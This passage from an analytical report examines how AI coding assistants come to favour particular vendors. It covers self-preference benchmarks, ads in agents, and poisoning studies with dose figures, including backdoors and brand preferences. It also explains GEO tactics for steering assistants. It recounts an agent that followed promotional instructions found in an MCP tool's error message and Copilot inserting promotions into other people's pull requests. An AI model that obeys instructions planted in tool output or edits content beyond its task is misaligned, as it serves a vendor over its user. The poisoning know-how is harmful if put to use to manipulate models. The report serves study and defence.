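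The order of the list strongly affected agents' choices. In a follow-up test on a few of the models, agents chose their maker's service in 67.3% of the relevant files when it came first on the list and in 30.2% when it came last. This 37-point gap is almost as large as the biggest bias in the main results. In single answers, the effect varied by model. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro chose their maker's service more often when it came last, while Granite chose its maker's more often when it came first.

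Leaving a company off the list had the strongest effect. Agents then chose their own maker's services in only 0.7% of files, even though the prompt allowed unlisted services. Anyone who writes an assistant's list of approved services can therefore strongly influence what it picks, even without access to the model.

### Early choices that spread through a project

Catal and colleagues also looked at projects in which an agent used its maker's service in the first file, and measured how much of the code in the four later, unrelated files used the same company's services. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file in 149 of the 197 runs in which the script could identify a company. In those 149 runs, Google's share of the later files was 90.3%. The maker's share was 79.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 66.1% for Nova Pro. It was 77.8% for Qwen 3.6 Plus, but that model had started with an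 Alibaba service in only nine runs.

In one run of the logging scenario, Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok-4.1 Fast all wrote their log messages to Amazon's service. Nova Pro also used Amazon to summarise incidents, index the messages for search, translate them and check them for unsafe text. DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok-4.1 Fast, the two controls, used other companies for all four jobs.

Staying with one company can be sensible, because the developer has one account to manage and one bill to pay, and services from the same company often share a login. But it also makes the company harder to leave.

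### Other explanations

Catal and colleagues tested whether agents seem more biased only because they see the whole project in advance. They asked three models to write all ten files in one answer, without an agent's tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 43.2% of the four main files, compared with 79.0% as an agent. Nova Pro used Amazon's services in 23.3%, compared with 70.0% as an agent. Working as an agent therefore made a large difference for these two models, but little for GPT-5.4 Mini.

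The harness could also have produced the effect, so the researchers repeated the agent runs with OpenAI's Agents SDK. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias was nearly the same, at +37.2 points, and Nova Pro's was +22.9. The small effects for Granite and Qwen nearly disappeared, which suggests treating them with caution.

The results could also depend on which models served as controls, so the researchers recalculated the bias with every possible subset of the three. Every significant positive effect remained positive, but the sizes varied. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias as an agent ranged from +29.6 to +53.6 points.

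For OpenAI, the result depends on whether Microsoft's cloud services count as its own. When GPT-5.4 Mini worked as an agent, OpenAI's services accounted for 15.0 of the 18.2 points of bias. In single answers, GPT-5.4 used Microsoft's cloud slightly less often than the controls did. These figures aren't evidence that OpenAI's models consistently favour its partner Microsoft.

A model might keep using its maker's services because one company's services suit a whole project. To test this, the researchers compared the models with controls that had made the same first choice in the same scenario. Google's share of the later files was 91.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45.2% for the controls. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 and Nova Pro also kept using their makers' services far more often than the controls did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

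The researchers then wrote the first file themselves, using a service from Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Of the later code, 78.2% stayed with that company when it was the model's own maker, compared with 50.3% when it was a competitor. When the model switched to another company, it usually chose its own maker. The first choice thus influences later ones whichever company it favours, and so does the model's preference for its maker.

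Finally, an agent might plan the whole project around one company before writing anything. When the researchers revealed the tasks one at a time, persistence fell from 94.6% to 75.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash but did not fall in Nova Pro. Planning therefore explains some of the persistence in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not most of it.

### Models and settings that VIBench did not cover

Catal and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic or Meta, or any that Microsoft trains itself. They used DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI only as controls, so the results can't show whether those companies' models favour their own services. The closest evidence on Anthropic is Ong's finding that Claude Code picked Bun, which Anthropic owns, far more often than Codex did. That comparison had no unaffiliated control, and each agent's maker had its own interests.

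VIBench's prompts required the model to use an outside service. Rates may be lower in ordinary work, where a model can also write the feature itself, as Claude Code often did in Amplifying's surveys. All the tasks were in Python, and the researchers ran the agents in general-purpose harnesses, without the instructions and tools that commercial products such as Codex CLI or Cursor add.

Catal and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of intent. They measured what the models wrote but couldn't determine why. A company might train its model on more of its own documentation simply because it has more of it at hand, without intending to increase sales. The results also don't show that the chosen services were worse than the alternatives, or that any developer paid more because of the models' choices.

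### How a maker or operator could steer on purpose

A maker that wanted to steer developers toward its own services could do so in training. If the examples it selects regularly use its cloud services, the model may learn to prefer those services. The maker could defend each example as correct, working code.

An operator can instead use the system prompt to name a preferred service, or to list several with the operator's partner at the top. The VIBench results on list order suggest that the order could have a large effect, although in those tests the list was part of the user's request. Users may not realise that this is happening. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes a study in which a chatbot worked undisclosed advertisements into its answers. Many participants said that the AI had influenced their decisions.

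The harness's maker can also favour particular vendors by deciding which outside products get special support. In March 2026, Claude Code's code became public by accident. Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, searched it for vendor names and found more than 120 companies. Many of the references had nothing to do with promotion. Some helped Claude Code recognise the format of a company's secret keys so that it would not upload them, and others recorded which hosting platform a session was running on.

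Three of the lists could give a vendor an advantage:

- The first contained 489 names of tools from MCP servers. When Claude Code called one of them, it condensed the result into a short summary on the developer's screen. Results from other tools appeared in full, which makes the screen harder to read.
- The second contained 88 websites and sections of sites, mostly documentation, that Claude Code could open on its own initiative.
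- The third contained two tips suggesting that the developer install a plugin. One was for Anthropic's own design plugin and the other was for the hosting company Vercel.

Ong and Vikati state that none of this special handling changes which tools Claude recommends. Their February survey supports this indirectly, because being on the list of websites was neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to be the top pick. The list included Redux, which Claude Code never picked, and the documentation for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, which it never picked for deployment. The list omitted Stripe and Resend, the leading picks for payments and email, and included Prisma but not Drizzle, the rival that Opus 4.6 preferred.

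The Vercel tip came closest to a promotion because it recommended a named company's add-on to the developer. It appeared when Claude Code detected Vercel's command-line program or a Vercel settings file, so most people who saw it probably already used Vercel. Nothing in the code indicates that Vercel paid for it. Ong and Vikati describe such lists as distribution channels, a view that suits their business of advising vendors.

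### Vendors' messages inside add-ons

Partners can also reach the assistant through their own add-ons. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced in November that vendors can include Skills with the tools on their MCP servers. When a developer connects to a company's server to look up data, the company can now also give the assistant written guidance. That guidance might only explain how to use the tools properly, but it gives the vendor more room to influence the assistant than a short tool listing does.

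*Ads in MCP Tool Results* (yahhi, 2026) describes a case from the same week involving an MCP server run by Notion, which sells software for notes and databases. A user's agent reached the hourly limit on one of Notion's tools, got the data another way and completed the task. It then ended its answer by offering a free trial of Notion's business plan. The user at first thought that Claude itself was running the promotion. When asked, the agent said it was following instructions in Notion's error message to mention the offer even if it had found another way to finish.

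Notion can reasonably tell customers that they have reached a limit and can pay to raise it, but the user couldn't tell who this message came from. yahhi, a developer who traced the message through public logs, found that it had grown from a short error in July to detailed instructions by 11 November. The message promoted an upgrade to a product the user already had, so it isn't evidence that an add-on can make an agent switch vendors.

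### Advertising in coding tools

The clearest example of paid placement comes from Amp (2025), which launched a free, ad-funded version of its coding agent. The advertisers included the database companies PlanetScale and Prisma and the login provider WorkOS, all of which sell products that an agent might add to a project. Amp chose the ads based on the user's code and promised that they would appear separately from the agent's answers and never influence them.

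Amp's ads were nevertheless unusually closely tied to the agent's work, because the user could ask the agent to try an advertiser's product in the project. *My coding agent has ads now*, on ben.page, points out that an ad could invite the user to add a login system, and the agent would then add it. The advertising was open, since the user could see the ad and had to accept the offer, but it removed nearly all the usual effort between seeing an ad and using the product.

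Amp's *The Frontier Is Now Free* adds that users could turn off the text-only ads by paying for the service. Amp showed no ads when the agent ran without a person present. No one has published a test of whether the agent picked advertisers' products more often. Such a test would have been difficult at first because Amp did not guarantee which model the free version used.

Amp's ad sales soon reached a rate of more than $10 million a year, but Amp later dropped the ads. It said that the ads did not pay for enough use of the best models and that OpenAI's heavily discounted subscriptions gave users better value. Amp also said that advertisers had been happy. Other companies could try funding agents with ads if agents become cheaper to run.

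In March 2026, a developer named Zach Manson reported that a colleague had asked GitHub's Copilot to correct a typo in a pull request. Copilot corrected it and also added a message to the description promoting its own coding agent and Raycast, an app for launching programs and searching a computer. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) reports that a search found the same text in more than 11,000 pull requests.

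Copilot had previously put such tips in pull requests it created itself. Martin Woodward, a GitHub vice president, explained that the problem began when GitHub let users call Copilot into any pull request, according to TechSpot. The message could then look as though the human author had written it. Copilot's principal product manager, Tim Rogers, said the tips were meant to teach developers new ways to use the agent, but accepted that changing other people's pull requests had been a mistake. GitHub then removed the tips from pull requests.

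GitHub told Windows Central that a "programming logic issue" had put a tip in the wrong place, and that it "does not and does not plan to include advertisements in GitHub". Notebookcheck reported that Raycast denied having a joint marketing arrangement with Microsoft, GitHub's owner. The episode is therefore evidence of promotion but not of paid placement, and the messages did not change which packages Copilot installed. It does show that a maker can insert promotional text into thousands of projects before anyone objects publicly.

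### What the makers promise about advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. In August it announced that the ads had reached five more countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of that month, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026).

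Only adults on ChatGPT's Free plan and low-cost Go plan see the ads. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads are labeled and appear below an answer or while ChatGPT generates an image. When several ads are eligible, OpenAI considers their relevance and the advertisers' bids. It promises that ads do not influence answers. The ads run on separate systems, and the model can't see an ad unless the user shares it in the chat.

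OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* confirms that the Free and Go plans also include Codex. OpenAI lists no ad placements inside the coding agent, but someone who asks ChatGPT which email service to use could see an ad for one below the answer. If OpenAI keeps ads separate from answers, as it describes, the ad doesn't affect what the model recommends. Outsiders can't inspect the advertising system, so they would have to test this by comparing answers.

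Anthropic has ruled out advertising in Claude. Its *Claude is a space to think* promises that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that the answers will not contain "third-party product placements our users did not ask for". Anthropic argues that people find it hard to tell whether a recommendation inside an answer has a commercial motive. It also expects advertising to expand once a company depends on the revenue. Anthropic may reconsider the policy, but says it would explain its reasons.

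The tip for Vercel's plugin arguably conflicts with this policy, because it was an unrequested suggestion about another company's product. However, Claude Code's harness displayed the tip, so it was not strictly part of Claude's answer, and it may have been useful to existing Vercel customers.

Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) reports that Google announced ads in AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries it shows with search results, in October 2024. The announcement concerned search, not Google's coding assistants.

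OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises are about advertisers and other companies' products. A model maker could keep every such promise and still have a model with the kind of bias that VIBench measures. It could even train the model to prefer its own cloud service, since no advertiser would be involved.

### Disclosure and self-preferencing law

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the commission's Endorsement Guides explain how this applies to recommendations. Someone who endorses a product must clearly disclose a connection with the seller, such as payment, if the audience would not expect it and it could affect how much they trust the endorsement. An undisclosed fee for recommending an email service would be a problem by that standard. A model's preference for its maker's service is harder to fit under the rule, because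 no outside seller has paid for it and users may already know who made the model.

European Union law deals with self-preference more directly. The Digital Markets Act bars "gatekeepers", very large platform companies designated by the European Commission, from ranking their own products more favourably than similar products from other firms. The act's definition of ranking covers virtual assistants as well as search engines. However, the ban applies only to the services named in a company's designation, so the designation of Google's search engine does not automatically cover a Google coding agent. The ban is also easier to apply to a list of results than to an agent that writes a single service into a program without showing alternatives.

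## Changing the choice through training data

A vendor usually has no say in how another company trains its model, but it can publish text that the company may collect. It can publish many tutorials, example repositories and forum answers that feature its product, hoping that some end up in the training data. It can also try data poisoning, which means placing text in the training data to change the model's later behaviour. Poisoning uses relatively few documents, written to create one specific association. Researchers have changed the behaviour of small models this way, but it is much less certain that a planted preference for a vendor would survive the full training of a leading model.

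### How text becomes a preference

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it from the web. If tutorials on sending email often import one company's package, the model learns to give that package a higher probability in similar code. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) reviews earlier research reporting that models recall names in proportion to how often they appear in pretraining text, and recall rare ones poorly. Twist and colleagues list frequent use in open-source code and later tuning as likely causes of the library preferences they found, but they tested neither.

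Experiments that change the training data give stronger evidence. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed documents in which the terms of a fact appeared together. Adding them generally helped the model learn the fact and removing them hindered it, but neither guaranteed the result. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued a model's pretraining on false statements and found that its preferred answer tended to stay the same for a long time and then switch abruptly. Both studies concern facts rather than vendor choices, but they suggest that doubling the number of tutorials for a vendor won't necessarily double their effect.

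How favourably the text presents the product also matters. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) describes a version of Qwen-7B tuned on 700,000 examples to judge whether advertisements were relevant. Randomly removing half of one retailer's examples hardly changed the model's preference for that retailer, but removing half of the retailer's favourable examples reduced that preference.

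### How later tuning changes the pick

After pretraining, the maker tunes the model in several stages, which can strengthen or weaken what it learned. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. The models usually answered Nike when asked to name a running-shoe brand, but Brooks when asked for a recommendation and then a single pick. The most common answer changed between the two requests in 26 categories, though not for cloud providers.

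Parikh then examined three open models whose maker had released a copy after each stage of training. The first stage after pretraining uses example answers, and the next, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers to the same request to make the better one more likely. Parikh gave each copy a short list that included both the brand models usually name and the brand they usually pick, and compared the probabilities of the two. The table covers the 26 categories in which those brands differ.

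| Model | Share for the usual pick after pretraining | After training on example answers | Change from preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

The preference-tuning data contained almost no advice about these brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers for OLMo 3, Parikh found only three in which the better answer named the brand that models usually pick. The preference may instead come from the models that rate the answers. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu 3, and preference tuning moved Tulu's picks 8 points toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14 points).

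All three models came from one laboratory, and in OLMo 3 7B the answers the model actually wrote changed only in the last training stage, reinforcement learning. Parikh also asked about consumer brands, not packages. If the pattern holds for developer tools, a vendor's published text can make its product a candidate, but a later training stage that the vendor can't influence strongly affects which candidate the model chooses.

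### Slow to arrive and hard to withdraw

New text can become part of a model's built-in knowledge only when the maker collects it and trains a new version. The wait can be long. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's reliable knowledge was already ten months out of date. A vendor that wants quick results has to use pages the assistant reads while handling a request.

The effect of training is also harder to undo. If a vendor deletes a misleading web page, an assistant can no longer fetch it, but a model that has already learned from the page stays influenced for as long as people use that model. The influence may not carry over to the next model, because the maker collects and filters the text again and may tune the model differently. Claude's switch from Prisma to Drizzle shows how quickly a preference can disappear between versions.

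An assistant that can search the web may still answer from memory. In a spot check, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search and asked it to recommend and pick a brand in each of the 42 categories, and it never searched. The check covered only one model answering short questions about brands, and coding agents can search far more often, as Codex did in Armature's sessions.

### Publishing in volume

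A vendor can make its product appear more often in training data without using false statements or hidden text. It can pay for accurate tutorials, publish sample applications and answer questions on forums, all of which also help human readers. But the assistant's user doesn't see this material or who wrote it, and can't tell how much it contributed to a recommendation.

A vendor only has to outweigh the web text about the task its product performs, not the whole web. For a common task such as sending email, that text already includes years of code using competing services. A new or specialised task has less competing text, so the same number of tutorials should have more effect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, make a similar point about languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily write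 a large share of the available text.

No published experiment has tracked a vendor's tutorials into a training set and measured their effect on what the next model picks. Redux and PayPal show that frequent mentions are not enough to make a model pick a product. If a model picks a vendor more often after a publishing campaign, the vendor may also have improved its product, gained real users who wrote about it, or benefited from a change in the model's tuning.

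### Early experiments on code completion

Research on poisoning code models began before today's assistants. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues attacked two systems that suggested the next few words of code as a programmer typed. One used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other was the team's version of Microsoft's Pythia. They trained both on 2,800 popular Python repositories from GitHub.

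The researchers wanted the systems to suggest three insecure settings. The first was ECB, a way of encrypting data that reveals patterns because it turns identical blocks of text into identical encrypted blocks. The second was an obsolete version of the protocol that protects internet connections. The third was a low number of rounds when turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess. For each setting, the researchers added at least 800 files containing the insecure choice to the training data.

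In the GPT-2 system, ECB went from never being the top suggestion for the encryption setting to being it every time. The obsolete protocol rose from 2.2% to 90.5%, and the low number of rounds from 0.6% to 77.4%. Pythia was harder to change and never gave ECB as its top suggestion, although the obsolete protocol rose from 0% to 39.5%. Overall accuracy hardly changed in either system, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the attack.

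Schuster and colleagues also tried to limit the attack to certain projects. They trained the GPT-2 system to suggest ECB in code with features typical of a chosen repository. ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5% of cases in the chosen repositories but also in 22.0% elsewhere, so the attack was only partly selective.

The researchers used small models and planted insecure settings rather than a preference for a vendor. Still, the experiment shows that repeated examples can change a narrow technical choice without making the model noticeably worse. More recent work includes *Poison with Style* (2026), which describes an attack that plants five kinds of security weakness in the output of code models.

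### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged the long-standing practice of describing poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which had made attacks on large models look impractical. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

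The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

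This result doesn't show that 250 tutorials can make a model prefer an email service. A rare trigger appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns no competing response to it, whereas a request to add email resembles a lot of ordinary code, much of which uses competing products. Souly and colleagues obtained similar results for a trigger that switched the model's output from English to German, and for one that made a tuned model comply with harmful requests, but none of these behaviours is a preference between products. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, and the team did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic tuning.

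Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* whether behaviour planted in pretraining survives later tuning on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then tuned the models on clean data to work as command-line agents. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. With one type of trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Clean tuning therefore does not reliably remove what a model learned in pretraining, and larger models may retain some planted behaviours better. But the behaviour again depended on a trigger, whereas a vendor would want its product chosen in ordinary requests.

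### Planting a preference for a brand

The closest published tests of a vendor preference concern well-known brands, not packages. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They wrote questions comparing 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and poisoned 0.1% of the data with answers that always favoured one of the two. There was no trigger, so the preference could affect anyone who asked about those products.

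The researchers tested each model on new questions about the same pairs. They counted a success when the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted brand than to one favouring its competitor. The poisoned models still showed a consistent bias after both training on example answers and preference tuning. The researchers warned that companies have a financial interest in making chatbots recommend their products.

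Graf and colleagues later found a much weaker lasting effect. They used three pairs of companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring one company, using 40 to poison the pretraining data and keeping 20 for the test. They then tuned the models on clean example answers. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned models preferred the promoted company than clean models of the same size did.

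| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the higher dose, the largest model shifted by 19 points before tuning and by only 2.6 points afterwards. A hundred times more poison made almost no difference to the shift that remained after tuning, which suggests that it may be little more than noise. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the 0.001% dose was about 520,000 tokens. That dose moved a brand preference by 11 points before tuning and by about 2 points afterwards. As a rough comparison, a slightly smaller dose of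 420,000 tokens planted a working backdoor in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment.

It is not clear why the two brand experiments differ. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained larger models and tested many more pairs, while Graf and colleagues used different tuning data and left out preference tuning. Both experiments measured the probability of prepared answers, without asking a model to write a program and checking which company's service it used, so the figures don't measure changes in how often an assistant picks a company's service.

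Someone who can influence the tuning data can steer an assistant's choices more directly. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used poisoned tuning data to make GPT-4.1 and three other models more favourable toward a chosen target, and the effect could survive attempts to clean the data. Tuning can also make promotion harder to notice. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) tuned Mistral-7B to prefer answers in which an inserted advertisement was less obvious, though it did not train the model to favour a vendor. Either approach would be difficult for an outside vendor because model makers usually select their tuning data privately. The risk is greater for a company that tunes a model on data from an unknown source.

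### Insecure code without a known intent

Training can also change the code a model writes in ways that nobody appears to have intended. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The company combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of a short description of whom the code was for, none of them relevant to the task. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

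With no such description, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have caused these differences.

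Another language model judged whether the code was secure. It was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored. Each version of the description produced only 250 answers, all to the same 50 tasks, so the exact size of any one increase is uncertain.

CrowdStrike could not determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected unrelated work. If so, a developer can unintentionally change the security of generated code in some contexts. The tests show why an unexplained pattern in a model's code, including a preference for one company, is not proof of intent, although the tests did not measure vendor preference.

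### Whether vendors can already do this to leading models

Getting text into the training data is the first obstacle. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on a public web page would get that far. They did not post comments on real sites, but inserted them into saved pages and ran those pages through the filters used for an open dataset called Dolma 3. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the inserted comments remained after software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

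0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, someone would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the final dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this possible with automated posting, although websites' spam protection could make it harder. The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment and is not an estimate of the number needed to create a vendor preference. Online advertisements did not work because the crawler did not save their text.

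Filtering removes most of the planted text, but it mainly targets low-quality text, so a well-written product comparison may get through. Some AI developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, about two thirds of the planted claims about brands survived rewriting.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, should reduce the benefit of publishing the same tutorial many times. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that deduplication may change how often facts appear in the training data. However, a filter that compared whole pages did not affect whether Graf and colleagues' comments survived.

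The amount of text needed is a bigger problem for a vendor. A dose of 0.1% is a billion tokens for every trillion in the training data, or 500,000 tutorials of 2,000 tokens each. A dose of 0.001% would still take 5,000 tutorials, and its effect nearly disappeared after tuning in Graf and colleagues' largest model. The task would be easier if the number of documents matters more than the percentage, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, but nobody has shown that this holds for a preference that competes with a large amount of ordinary text.

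The vendor would also have to wait for a new model, without knowing whether the maker had collected the vendor's text or how later tuning would change its effect. By then, the vendor's product or its competitors' products might have changed. On present evidence, these obstacles make a reliable, targeted campaign against a leading model unlikely, especially in a crowded category. A modest effect in a category with little competing text is more plausible.

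Outsiders would find it hard to rule out such an effect. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the exact sources of its training data. Model makers' private filters may also be stricter or looser than those used for Dolma 3. A planted preference without a trigger would look much like one learned from a product's ordinary popularity. No publicly documented case shows a vendor using training data to change a leading model's product choices, but a successful attempt could easily go unnoticed.

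Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that model makers plant harmless behaviours in their own large training runs, using several different amounts of planted data, and check which behaviours remain at the end. A maker could use the same method to test a preference between two invented packages, which would measure the risk without favouring a real company.

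## Web pages and repositories written to be recommended

A vendor that doesn't want to wait for the next model can publish pages for assistants to find when they search the web. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or arranging web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it more often. It can be as simple as writing clearly, but some publishers also invent evidence or fake a product's popularity.

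### What happens when an assistant searches

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, use the term "generative engine" for a system that searches the web and writes an answer from the pages it finds. A coding assistant that searches for a product works in much the same way:

1. The model turns the request into one or more search queries. "Add email sending to this app" might become a search for email services that suit the app's framework. If the model already has a product in mind, it may search for that product by name, and competitors' pages may never appear.
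2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages. Publishers can improve their rank with ordinary search engine optimization, such as choosing the right keywords and getting links from other sites.
3. The assistant reads some of the pages. How it extracts text from a page, and how much text the model can take in at once, affect what reaches the model, as *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out. If a second model summarises the page first, as in Claude Code, still less of the publisher's wording may remain.
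4. The model compares the products, using the pages, its training and the project's files. The publisher's wording, statistics and claims about popularity can all count at this step.
5. The assistant writes its answer. A search chatbot may cite its sources, so the user can check who wrote them. An agent may go straight to installing a package.

None of this matters if the assistant doesn't search, and Claude Code searched far less often than Codex in Armature's sessions.

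### How GEO measures visibility

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced GEO as a way for website owners to get more attention in AI-written answers. A conventional search engine shows a list, so a page's rank is a good measure of its visibility. A generative engine combines several pages in one text, so the researchers measured how much of the answer cites each page, and gave more weight to sentences near the beginning:

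Visibility of a page = Σ (words in s × e^(−position of s ÷ N)) ÷ total words in the answer

The sum covers each sentence s that cites the page, and N is the number of sentences in the answer. If a sentence cites several pages, they share its words equally. The researchers then rescale the scores so that the cited pages' scores add up to 100%.

Suppose an answer has four sentences of 20 words each. The first cites page A, the second page B, and the last two page C. By word count alone, A and B would each get 25% of the visibility and C would get 50%. The weights for the four positions are about 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37, which add up to 2.23. Page A's share is therefore 0.78 ÷ 2.23, or 35%. Page B gets 27% and page C gets 38%. C has twice as many words as A but only slightly more visibility, because its sentences come last.

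A second measure uses GPT-3.5 to score seven less tangible qualities, such as how much the answer relies on a page and how likely a user is to click its citation. The researchers adjusted these scores to have the same average as the first measure.

### What the first GEO experiment found

The researchers collected 10,000 questions and used 1,000 for the test. For each question, they took the top five Google results, chose one page at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered the question using the five pages. The table gives the chosen page's average visibility.

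| Change to the page | Visibility by words and position | Visibility as scored by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Add keywords from the question | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| Use unusual words | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| Use a more authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| Make the writing more fluent | 24.7 | 21.9 |
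| Add statistics | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 24.7 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 40%" is relative. Adding quotations raised a page's average share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, an increase of 41% but only 7.9 percentage points. Adding keywords, a traditional search engine technique, slightly reduced the page's share.

The researchers also tried several methods on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service. Adding quotations raised the first measure from 24.1 to 29.1, and adding statistics raised it to 26.2. Adding keywords lowered the first measure but raised the second from 24.7 to 28.1.

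The gains also changed when competitors used the same method. When the researchers rewrote all five pages to cite sources, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility and the top-ranked page lost 30.3%. Aggarwal and colleagues see this as an opportunity for small websites, which struggle to rank highly in ordinary search results, but a dishonest publisher with a low-ranked page has the same opportunity. Making all five pages more fluent had little effect, ranging from a loss of 4.4% to a gain of 5.2%, which suggests that much of the benefit of better writing comes from writing better than competitors.

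The experiment does not separate true from invented evidence. In one published example, the rewriting model added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. A vendor can use the same method with real or made-up measurements.

It also measures citations, which are closer to mentions than to choices. About 80% of the questions were informational, and only 10% were about buying or doing something. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the exact gains are weak evidence about current assistants.

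### Later tests

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) introduced AutoGEO, which automatically works out rules about the pages an engine favours and rewrites other pages to follow them. In tests on three sets of questions, AutoGEO made pages more visible than earlier GEO methods did, without making the answers less useful. It also outperformed deliberately manipulative text. The company Vody partly funded the research.

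*E-GEO* (2025) tested shopping recommendations from five engines, comparing fifteen hand-written strategies with a program that repeatedly improved its own rewriting instructions. The program beat all fifteen by a substantial margin and arrived at a similar strategy across products and engines, so a vendor may not need a separate version of its page for each assistant.

E-GEO also added a short clause to the engine's prompt that flagged questionable content. Overt manipulation then became a disadvantage, and the program moved towards ordinary persuasive writing. An assistant's maker can apparently discourage the crudest tricks with a small change to the prompt, but the vendor with the best-written page would still have an advantage.

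Most of these experiments leave out the search itself. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) explains that GEO researchers usually keep the set of pages fixed and change only the wording. The measured gain therefore applies only to pages the engine has already found. A vendor gains nothing from better wording if its page never appears in the search results. However, a rewrite that also improves the page's search rank could have a larger effect than the experiments show.

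An older line of research tried to manipulate product rankings directly. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a draft by Kumar and Lakkaraju, who showed that specially constructed text could make a language model recommend a product more prominently. This is more clearly an attack than GEO, because the added text is meant to manipulate the model and gives customers no useful information.

### False signs of popularity and authority

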